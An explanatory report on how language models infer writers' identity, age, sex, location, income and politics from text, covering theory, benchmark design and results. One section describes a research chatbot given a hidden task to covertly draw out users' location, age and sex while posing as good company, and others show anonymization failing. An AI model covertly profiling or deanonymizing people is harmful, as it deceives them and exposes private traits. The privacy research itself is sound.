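# How language models infer an author's identity, traits and political stance from text

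## What writing reveals about its author, and why text prediction would learn it

Author inference means working out, from a text alone, who wrote it or what kind of person wrote it. Scholars have long done this with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often do it too, using clues the writer did not mean to give. Developers generally train these models to predict text, not to profile writers. The usual explanation for the ability is that information about the writer makes text easier to predict, so models learn to infer it.

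An invented post shows the kinds of clue involved:

> Bus up Leith Walk after nights, dead on my feet. Two NSTEMIs and a GI bleed before midnight and still no registrar on the rota. The health board can organise a new logo but it cannae organise a locum.

"Cannae" is Scots for "cannot", and "organise" with an s is a British spelling. Leith Walk is a street in Edinburgh. NSTEMI is clinicians' shorthand for a type of heart attack, a registrar is a fairly senior hospital doctor still in training, and a locum is a stand-in. The topic is a night shift, and the last sentence gives an opinion of the management. The writer doesn't mention a job or a home town, but most British readers would guess a hospital worker in Edinburgh. They would be less sure whether the writer is a doctor or a nurse, since either might miss a registrar.

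That guess concerns author attributes, which are facts that the writer shares with other people, such as age, sex, location, income, politics or expertise. Identity is which particular person wrote the post, out of the thousands who work in Edinburgh's hospitals. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short list of traits leaves most of an individual unspecified. Stance is the position a text or its author takes on a named target, usually for, against or neutral. Here the stance is against the health board. A stance can belong to a single document, while an attribute belongs to a person, and datasets reflect this. For example, *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) predicts stance from one labelled tweet but age and occupation from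 everything a person has written.

The voice in the post may not match its writer's real traits, because a novelist in Toronto could have written it for a character. People also change register outside fiction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and allows that the same speaker may write formally at work and casually with friends. A single text can also hold several voices. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which a man secretly wants the job his ex-colleague has asked him to recommend her for. They argue that to continue the story well, a model has to track what each of the two believes and wants, and what the story's implied author intends.

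### Text as a mixture of authors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. In bits, −log p is 1 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and about 6.6 for a token given 0.01. Apart from occasional bylines, the text has no labels showing who wrote it.

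In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large. A model that predicts text this well may well use cues that human readers miss.

To see why the author would be one of those cues, treat the whole body of text as a mixture over authors:

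p(x) = Σₐ p(a) p(x | a)

Here p(a) is the share of texts that come from author a (or from a kind of author, such as doctors), and p(x | a) is the probability that this author writes the text x. The author is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain the text one does observe. The best prediction for the next token w then follows from the rules of probability:

p(w | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) p(w | x, a)

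The formula predicts the next text by averaging what each possible author would write next, weighted by how probable that author is given the text so far. Kang and colleagues use the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, and their latent variable is the speaker's whole state, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

Suppose doctors are 10% of writers. A certain phrase has probability 0.05 in a doctor's text and 0.001 in anyone else's. Once the phrase has appeared, the probability that the writer is a doctor is

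(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.0059 ≈ 0.85

Suppose also that a technical term comes next with probability 0.8 in text by doctors and 0.1 in text by others. Without the phrase, the best estimate of the term's probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. With the phrase, it rises to 0.847 × 0.8 + 0.153 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69. In texts that contain the phrase, a program that kept predicting 0.17 would have an average loss of 1.85 bits on whether the term comes next, compared with 0.89 bits for a program that updated. Training reduces this loss, so it favours the program that updates.

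The arithmetic also shows that the program has reason to model the voice in a text, and to track facts about the person behind it only so far as they change the words. If a nurse and a doctor would write a given text with equal probability, the text cannot shift the odds between them. If a novelist imitates doctors perfectly, the novelist's text gets the 0.85 too.

Experiments support the claim that knowing the author helps predict text. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) describes an early statistical model that learned which topics each author writes about. When only a few words of a new document were available, it predicted the other words better than a model with topics alone, because knowing the author gave it a better starting guess. In *Human Language Modeling* (2022), Soni, Matero and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on posts by about 96,000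 social media users and had it carry a running summary of each user's earlier posts. For users outside the training data, its perplexity was 26.1, against 48.5 for a GPT-2 trained on the same posts one at a time. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. This large gain may come only partly from users' traits, because earlier posts also contain ongoing topics, friends' names and other context.

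Larger models might already get most of this from the text itself. The 2026 study by Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers left the model unchanged, trained simple classifiers on its output, and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. Adding the author's other texts raised the score for occupation from 47.5 to 53.6 but lowered the score for stance from 64.3 to 63.0. After further pretraining on text grouped by author, the stance score was 67.1. It seems that a model has to learn how to use a person's other writing before that writing helps it identify the stance in one tweet.

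The mixture account fits pretrained models best. Companies then train these models further into assistants with one consistent voice, and Kang and colleagues show that this changes the models' predictions. The assistant versions assigned very low perplexity to their own output and markedly higher perplexity to human text, while the pretrained versions assigned almost the same perplexity to both. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which the internal features of pretrained models kept much the same meaning after the later training, so an assistant may still represent who is writing to it.

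### Andreas's agent-model argument

The standard statement of the idea is *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas. He claims that when language models predict the next word, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. He also claims that these representations causally affect the model's output, roughly as a speaker's intentions affect speech.

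Andreas begins with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and one third believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article is a string of ten propositions from one author, with no label. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, the network mostly did not mix authors up in the articles it generated. Of those articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations) identified the author type with 98% accuracy at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equal in size and share nothing, that is about the highest accuracy possible,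 because an author who believes everything will open with five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen and can't yet be distinguished from an A-type or B-type author. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The argument extends to internet text through an account of how people write. They have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write. Texts in a collection often contradict one another, but most individual documents are internally consistent. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person who does would believe.

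As evidence from real text, Andreas cites Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers set its value by hand, the sentiment of the generated reviews changed to match. In this report's terms, that neuron tracks something close to a stance on a product.

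Andreas says the model as a whole is not an agent with beliefs, since its opinions change from one sample to the next. The experiments, all in English, show "narrow slices useful for specific tasks" rather than general-purpose representations of what people think. Real models also make mistakes that the toy model did not. In one sample from the paper, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child. Andreas expects such failures because the model has to discover the latent variable without labels and with few constraints on what it should be, and this kind of learning often finds the wrong one. In the doctor example, the model might learn "medical text", which would also cover patients' forums.

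### The case that word correlations suffice

The numbers in the doctor example do not show that the model needs any notion of a doctor. A program could store the term's probability of 0.69 after the phrase as a fact about two strings of words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes the same choice for a scene in a bar, where the last few words alone would not show that a drink is a more likely continuation than a three-course menu. One possible assumption is that the word "bar" keeps its influence over a long distance. Another is that the document has a latent context that shifts all the probabilities. Either can account for the prediction, so good prediction does not show which one describes the inside of the model.

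The best-known version of the sceptical view is the "stochastic parrot" argument that Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that human readers build a partial model of whoever wrote a text, even a stranger. A language model, in their view, only stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how they combine in its training data, and the impression of an author behind its output comes from the reader. Andreas and the sceptics agree that the model as a whole does not intend to communicate anything, but disagree about whether statistics about how words combine can produce an internal variable that represents the writer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tests that resemble invented languages to argue against the strong form of the sceptical claim, that surface patterns such as token co-occurrence can ultimately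 explain all model behaviour.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much plain correlations can do by rerunning four published analyses that had read place, time, pain and emotion out of language models' activations. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averages of these vectors, which ignore word order, explained 50–59% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, compared with 88–91% for probes on Llama-2, an older Meta model. The averages also picked the right one of twelve emotions for 41–51% of short stories that never named the emotion, compared with 8% for random guessing. The words most associated with places further east included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". These results are about place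 names and stories rather than writers, but the Edinburgh post contains the same spelling clue. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot by itself show that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

The argument on the other side is that inferring a trait of the author takes less storage. With a thousand telltale phrases and a thousand technical terms, a program that stores every pairing needs a million numbers. A program that uses the phrases to infer that the writer is a doctor, then predicts the terms from that, needs a few thousand. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a mathematical link between what a next-token predictor represents and the probabilities of the latent concepts given the text. The proof assumes ample data, a sufficiently expressive model, successful training, and a next token that depends on the earlier text only through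 the concepts. The last assumption is strong for real prose. These are reasons to expect an author latent, an internal variable that describes the writer, but whether a given model has one must be tested by experiment. Pointing out that the model only ever learned to predict words does not settle the question either. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that this appeal to a model's causal history does not rule out attributing modest mental states such as beliefs.

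### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model knows who is writing" can mean any of the following:

1. The model's answers reveal the attribute. To test this, one takes texts by authors whose attributes are on record, asks the model, and counts how often it is right.
2. The model represents the attribute internally. The usual test is a probe on the activations, and after Barenholtz's results the probe should have to beat static word vectors on the same texts.
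3. The representation changes what the model writes. This takes an intervention: change the activations, a technique called steering, and see whether the output changes as it would for a different author.

Andreas's two claims are versions of the second and third, with beliefs and goals in place of age or occupation. Those two are easy to confuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that information that can be decoded from a model may play no robust or causal part in what the model does. It also describes a case in which researchers tested for a causal role. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board, and when researchers intervened on that picture, the model's behaviour changed.

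Philosophers have drawn a similar line. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria Harding proposed in 2023, under which an internal pattern represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent it. The 2025 paper keeps criteria close to the first two and drops the third. The third is hard to apply to author latents anyway, because a pattern can match the voice of a text but not the person who wrote it, as when the Toronto novelist's post activates a "Scottish hospital worker" pattern.

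The first claim can be true without the other two. A model might infer an author's occupation only when asked, and not represent it otherwise. The reverse can also happen, when an assistant trained to decline personal guesses still adjusts its replies to the apparent writer. Someone who wants to profile the author of the Edinburgh post needs only a correct answer, whether the model got it from a representation of a person or from the words that tend to appear alongside "cannae" and "NSTEMI".

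## Building a test with known authors

Any test of what a model's answers reveal about authors needs labels that describe those authors, such as "34, nurse, Edinburgh". *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) notes that privacy law and consent requirements make datasets of real users difficult to collect, share and reuse. Researchers therefore take labels from whatever sources they can find, and the meaning of a high score depends on the source.

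### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from records kept for another purpose. A conference's reviewing system stores who submitted each review, which let Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, check guesses about who wrote 15,136 unpublished reviews. Such records identify the writer but rarely include income or politics. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, checked guesses about academics on Twitter against their homepages and professional profiles. For celebrities, they gave GPT-4 the person's real name and asked whether each guess fitted its information about them. This measures only whether two models agree, so the scores for academics are better evidence.

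To test a method for linking accounts, researchers can create pairs that they know share an author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tested whether their method could match the halves. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. The researchers also removed identifying details from public profiles and used those, but the profiles' owners may never have cared about anonymity. They warn that both designs may overstate how many real users the method would find.

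Self-reports cover more attributes. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues used 10,000 posts by 1,000 members of a YouGov survey panel who had answered questions on nine attributes, including income and religiosity. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) used an earlier survey whose 2,010 participants had shared their Twitter IDs. To protect the participants' privacy, one of the survey's original authors ran the models and passed on the results under hashed usernames. With self-reports, researchers can find that a trait leaves no trace in the text, because the label exists whether or not a reader could have guessed it. However, people sometimes misreport, and panels differ from the general public. The YouGov panel is older and more centrist than Twitter's users,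 and only 17 of its members are Asian.

When nobody has asked the authors about themselves, researchers read the texts and guess, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) did for the PersonalReddit dataset in *Beyond Memorization*. In a similar study of Reddit users, two of Du and colleagues judged 1,000 attributes inferred by their system, AutoProfiler, and counted an attribute as correct only if both agreed. Every attribute that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence was judged correct. This shows that the system agrees with careful readers, but not that its inferences are correct. If the Edinburgh post came from the novelist in Toronto, the readers and the model would make the same mistake, and the model's answer would be counted as correct.

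Labels guessed by readers also miss whatever readers cannot detect. If a writer's punctuation indicates their age in a way that no human notices, the dataset will either have no age label for that writer or have a wrong one, in which case a model's correct answer is marked wrong. This is plausible because even GPT-2-large beat people at predicting the next token. Pagan and colleagues add that inferred labels can make a study circular, because the associations that produced the label may also drive the behaviour under study.

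The remaining option is to invent the authors first and generate their texts afterwards.

### SynthPAI

The best-known dataset of invented authors is SynthPAI, which Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 300 profiles with eight attributes each: age, sex, income level, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. GPT-4 also described how each person would probably write. After checking the profiles by hand, the researchers had language models play these people in simulated Reddit threads. Each thread began with a generated post on a topic likely to draw out personal details, and characters interested in the topic took turns replying over several rounds. The researchers instructed the models to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without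 stating its attributes outright. The dataset contains 103 threads with 7,823 comments.

A profile attribute is a fair label only if the comments hint at it, since a model cannot otherwise be expected to know that a character is, say, a widower. GPT-4 therefore tagged each comment with the attributes a reader could infer from it, producing 4,748 tags. A human reviewer checked every comment, corrected the tags and rated how hard each inference was, which left 4,730 tags. When the researchers combined these by profile, the reviewer's labels matched the profile 83% of the time. The 300 profiles contain 2,400 attribute values, but the final dataset has 1,110 labels because the researchers kept only the matches.

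That last step removes errors, but it also brings back the limits of human readers, because an attribute counts only if a person managed to infer it. It also leaves few labels for some attributes. There are 232 for occupation but only 36 for place of birth, where one answer changes the score by almost three percentage points.

To test realism, the researchers showed 40 people single comments from SynthPAI and from Reddit and asked which were real. The participants were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Whole threads are less convincing. In a published sample about gender roles at work, several characters in a row name a line of work and say that it isn't immune either. SynthPAI also has less text per user. Du and colleagues count an average of 26 comments of 19 words each per SynthPAI user, compared with 857 posts and comments of 42 words each for the very active Reddit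 users in their own data.

Results on SynthPAI resemble results on real text. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the PersonalReddit experiments on SynthPAI with 18 models. Accuracy was about 10% lower overall, but the models ranked in the same order, with GPT-4 first at 76%. GPT-4 scored 12.3 points lower than on the real data for relationship status and 5.2 points higher for education. The researchers attribute much of the drop to real people sometimes stating their age or location outright. SynthPAI therefore seems suitable for ranking models but less so for estimating how many real people a model could profile. The comparison can't show that accuracy on either dataset reflects the truth about authors, since the PersonalReddit labels were themselves readers' guesses.

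Populations generated by models can also reproduce stereotypes and suppress variation, as *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* points out. A model might do well on SynthPAI because it shares the generating model's idea of how a retired bus driver writes. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, SopriBench, with 50 invented users, 500 posts and 1,569 images. These users may be stereotyped too, but the benchmark's creators planned which clue to plant in which post, so they can tell exactly what a model missed.

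### Contamination

Contamination means the test texts or their answers were in the model's training data. A model trained on a signed copy of an essay may name its author from memory. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

One remedy is to use private texts, such as the unpublished reviews. The other is to use texts that appeared after the model's release. Desai and colleagues collected reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments published after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They explain that a model's stated knowledge cutoff is not enough, because it generally applies only to pretraining, and later training can include newer text. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting. The public texts appeared after its June 2026 cutoff but before its release, so its later training could have included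 them, and the private reviews are safer evidence for that model.

Neither remedy removes what a model already knows about the author. That knowledge is part of what a test of naming authors measures, but it can make a test of inferring attributes misleading, since a model that recognises a newspaper columnist can recall the columnist's politics without using any clue in the text. Du and colleagues tried to prevent this by masking names, places, organisations, events and numbers in tweets. Using authors the model doesn't know would be cleaner.

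### Leakage

A text that is new to the model can still reveal the answer, such as through a username or email signature. *AccretionLink* (2026), which tests on SynthPAI, gives its predictor only the comment text and withholds the username, the author's ID number, the generated description of writing style and the thread structure. Labels taken from users' own statements need similar care. *GraphProfiler* (2026) takes age and sex labels from Reddit users' flair, a tag shown beside the username, and removes direct self-disclosures from the comments.

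The software around the model can also reveal who wrote a text. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, quote the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. For nearly all later runs, they queried the models through an interface that does not pass on account data. They also found that in 106 of 1,559 public reviews, the reviewer cited their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those reviews and in 17% of the rest.

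Whether topic counts as leakage depends on what the test is meant to show. Someone profiling the writer of the Edinburgh post can fairly use the fact that it is about a hospital, but a test of whether a model recognises writing style should exclude such clues. Desai and colleagues measured the effect of topic with 34 recent computational linguistics papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when it had the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. The last gain may not all come from style, because a full paper also contains more information about its topic.

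Methods that learn from labelled examples, such as stylometric baselines and probes, also need the data split by author, so that everything a person wrote falls in the same set. Otherwise a classifier can do well on the test by learning that whoever mentions a dog called Biscuit is 34, which doesn't help with authors it hasn't seen. *AccretionLink* puts 157 SynthPAI profiles in the training set, 52 in a calibration set and 52 in the test set, and uses the test set only once.

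Splitting by topic is harder. In authorship verification, researchers often train on some topics and test on others, trusting the dataset's labels to keep them apart. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that "restaurants" and "cooking" have different labels but much the same vocabulary. They cite evidence of this problem in fan fiction from a 2021 competition, where supposedly separate topics shared names and keywords, and methods scored about as well on "unseen" topics as on familiar ones. Their remedy represents each topic by the average of its texts' vectors. It starts with the topic least like the others, then repeatedly adds the one with the lowest leakage score:

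leakage score = (mean similarity to the topics already chosen) × (highest similarity to any of them)

On the smaller datasets this produces, the ranking of methods changed less from one random split to another.

### Measuring the answers

The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first answer is right. Top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of the model's first three answers is right. It is useful for cities or occupations, where there are many possible answers. It is less useful for income in SynthPAI, which has only four levels, so three different random guesses would include the right one 75% of the time.

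Accuracy also has to beat the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. In a side experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to infer attributes from single posts. It got race right 79% of the time, which only matches the baseline because 79% of the panel is White. It identified 96% of the White authors, but only 17% of the Black authors and 22% of the Hispanic ones. It beat the baseline on gender (69% compared with 54%) and ideology (35% compared with 31%), but not on the other attributes. The posts averaged only 92 characters, so these results are weak evidence of what a model could infer from a long posting history.

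The 96% and 17% are recall, the share of all true cases that the model finds. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. A model can raise its precision by answering only when the evidence is strong, but this usually lowers its recall. For yes-or-no traits, recall is also called sensitivity, and specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the model correctly labels as not having it.

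Precision depends heavily on how common the trait is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts have some trait, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It correctly flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 accounts. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

so about 85% of the people it flags don't have the trait. On a test set with 100 people who have the trait and 100 who don't, the same classifier would flag 90 correctly and 5 wrongly, for a precision of 95%. To reach 90% precision among the 10,000 accounts without losing sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Overall accuracy is no guide here. The classifier is right about 95% of the accounts, while a program that never flags anyone is right about 99%.

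The check of SynthPAI's labels shows the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-4 wrongly tagged only about 1% of the cases in which the human saw nothing to infer. But those cases were about twelve times as common as the others, and the human rejected 14% of the tags. Yukhymenko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the human almost always confirmed GPT-4's tags.

Linking accounts raises the same problem. In most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, every account has a true match among the candidates. They call this a best case and note that when matches are very rare, any guess is probably wrong.

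A model's stated confidence can help separate good guesses from bad ones. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as it predicts, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence can be useful even when it is badly calibrated. On the public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and 27% of its answers correct. Yet when it reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open Chinese model, reported the highest average confidence of the five models tested but performed very poorly on every kind of text.

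## Inferring age, sex, location, income and expertise

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer from casual writing where people live, how old they are and what they earn. The best model, GPT-4, recovered most of what human readers had found, at about a hundredth of the cost. This was the founding study of attribute inference with large language models, and later researchers have reused its prompt and list of attributes.

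### The PersonalReddit study

PersonalReddit contains 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers took them from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as those for particular cities, new mothers or men with beards. Two of the researchers read every profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, the same ones that SynthPAI later used. They rated each inference from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. Unlike the models, they could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases.

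The readers produced 1,184 labels, and the main test used the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3, or about two of a possible eight labels per user. A score of 85% on this test therefore covers only traits that a person had already noticed, and doesn't mean that a model can fill in 85% of a stranger's profile.

Each model received a prompt that described it as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. The prompt contained one user's dated comments and instructions to reason step by step about their content and language, then give three guesses per attribute, starting with the best. The models received no examples and no extra training. GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Accuracy rose with size in Meta's Llama 2 models, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest.

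| Attribute | Form of the answer | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | two options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | four options | 91.5% |
| Location | free text | 86.2% |
| Age | within five years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | free text | 71.6% |
| Education | six options | 67.8% |
| Income | five options | 62.5% |

The income figure is based on only 40 labels. It rises to 87% with a second guess, partly because GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" first when the label was "no income".

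Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset a second time, the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, though cases on which two people agree may also just be easier. Contamination seems unlikely to explain the results. The researchers asked most of the models to continue 720 longer comments from their first part, and the models reproduced almost nothing beyond well-known jokes, links and quotations. They could not run this check on the Claude models.

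The labelling took 112 hours of work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Sending eight requests at once accounts for part of the 240-fold difference in time, but someone profiling thousands of people would do the same.

### From clue to inference

To protect real users, the published examples are invented but modelled on the dataset. In one, someone discussing their commute complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right starts from the left-hand side of the road and waits there for the lights to change. The manoeuvre is rare in most of the world but common in central Melbourne, where it keeps cars off the tram tracks. A single mention is therefore strong evidence, like the telltale phrase in the doctor example. GPT-4 made this connection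 and answered Melbourne. The commute also suggests that the writer lives there, because a tourist might mention a hook turn but wouldn't always get stuck at the same one.

Other inferences take more steps. A student in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male. Another writer remembers watching the 1969 Moon landing in first grade, so they were born around 1963.

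A person with enough general knowledge and patience could make all of these inferences, and none of them depends on writing style. GPT-4's advantage seems to have been its breadth of knowledge, because it did better on labels of difficulty 4, which often required a human to look something up, than on labels of difficulty 3, which required more reasoning.

### Chatbots that ask and tools that delete

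Someone who controls a chatbot can steer the conversation to draw out clues. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the public task of being good company and the hidden task of finding out the user's location, age and sex. In each round, the chatbot privately noted what it had learned, then told a small story and asked a related question, for example about beer or local traffic. For ethical reasons, the users were also GPT-4, playing invented people under instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 such characters, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The result for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The simulation shows that the method can work, but real people may be more or less guarded than a model playing a role.

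The researchers also ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which replaced names, places, organizations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best on obvious statements. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the easiest labels and from 77.9% to 64.2% at difficulty 3. At difficulty 5 it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, which may be a difference of one answer, since those percentages match 9 and 8 right answers out of 13. The tool would probably leave in a mention of a hook turn, because it looks for place names and a hook turn is not one.

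### Labels that do not come from readers

PersonalReddit measures agreement with human readers, so tests with independent labels are an important check. Staab and colleagues ran one using a 2018 competition dataset that gives each Twitter user's sex and 100 of their tweets. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90.2%, when guessing would be right about half the time. The best competition entry, a system trained for the task, scored 82.2% on a different sample.

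Dating profiles cover more attributes because their writers state facts about themselves separately from their essays. In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4, about 300 words of essay text from each of several hundred OkCupid profiles written in 2012. Leaving out profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender barely changed the result.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5-turbo | Baseline |
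|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50.4% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60.2% |
| College education | 79% | 55.6% |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 66% | 53.2% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

The model was well above the baseline on gender, ethnicity and education, but only modestly above it on age, even though it only had to choose between two broad age groups. On sexuality it did much worse than always answering "straight" would have, because it labelled many straight writers gay or bisexual. Dating essays are also an easy source, because they are meant to describe the writer. On school essays about set topics, written too recently to be in its training data, the model identified gender with 80% accuracy.

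Models infer age more accurately from long comment histories. *GraphProfiler* reports a rerun of Staab and colleagues' prompt with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex beside their usernames. The model was right 93.8% of the time on sex and 92.1% of the time across both attributes combined, which implies about 90% on age. These users averaged 450 comments each. The scoring was also generous, because an answer such as "25–35" counted as right if the true age fell within that range.

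Most of those comments were probably irrelevant. The system in *GraphProfiler* records which posts each guess is based on, and for these users the median share was 2.6% of posts for age and 3.1% for sex. Given only those posts, GPT-4o got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts by the same person. A single post can therefore reveal a lot or nothing, depending on whether it contains a clue. This is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4.5's weak results on single tweets from the YouGov panel.

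Speech seems to contain fewer usable clues, or at least less obvious ones. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models two sets of transcribed podcast remarks and asked how likely the speakers were to share an attribute. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. A model that guessed at random would score 50%. When the two sets came from different episodes, the equal error rate for sex was 37.7% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 42.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models also did better than chance on accent but were close to chance on age.

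These numbers make the model look less accurate than it is, because it has to judge two people at once. If it guessed each speaker's sex with 75% accuracy and independent errors, it would get about 37.5% of pairs wrong. The result for age is even less informative, because Tsaprazlis and colleagues took their labels from software that analyzed the audio, and human listeners agreed with its age groups only 64% of the time.

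### Education, occupation and expertise

Researchers have mostly measured expertise indirectly, through education or occupation. On PersonalReddit, GPT-4 did worse on these two than on any other attribute except income. Some posts give plain evidence of education, as when a doctoral student mentions the stress of a master's degree. In a much less direct example, a writer complains that colleagues with a Magister, a higher degree, now earn more under a fixed salary table, and the reader has to infer that the writer stopped at a bachelor's.

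Inferring a writer's qualifications is different from inferring what they understand. The Edinburgh post shows medical knowledge, but a well-read medical secretary could have written it. None of these experiments required a model to judge how much a writer knew about a subject, so they support claims about inferring degrees and jobs better than claims about inferring expertise.

People rarely mention what they earn, so a reader usually has to infer income from something else. Staab and colleagues tested that step separately with US census records for about 1,000 people born abroad and living in New York. GPT-4 received a few facts about each person, such as occupation, sex and area of residence, instead of comments. Without training on the records, it predicted income almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 of them, and did nearly as well on sex and place of birth. GPT-4 seems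 to have already learned a good deal about how such traits correlate. When a model names a writer's income, it may have found only their occupation in the text and inferred the income from patterns in the population.

### Has accuracy improved?

The scores have risen since 2023, but they are hard to compare. PersonalReddit's creators kept it private to protect its users, and later researchers have used other texts. On SynthPAI, GPT-4 scored 76% in 2024, and *GraphProfiler* reports 88.7% for GPT-4o with the same style of prompt. But the later test used a smaller selection of labels and accepted looser matches, such as the right country instead of the city, so part of the gain may come from the scoring.

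Results for newer models still vary by attribute. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred personal information about users from their conversations with it. Its inferences about the languages people used received high scores 90% of the time, compared with 80% for interests, 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition.

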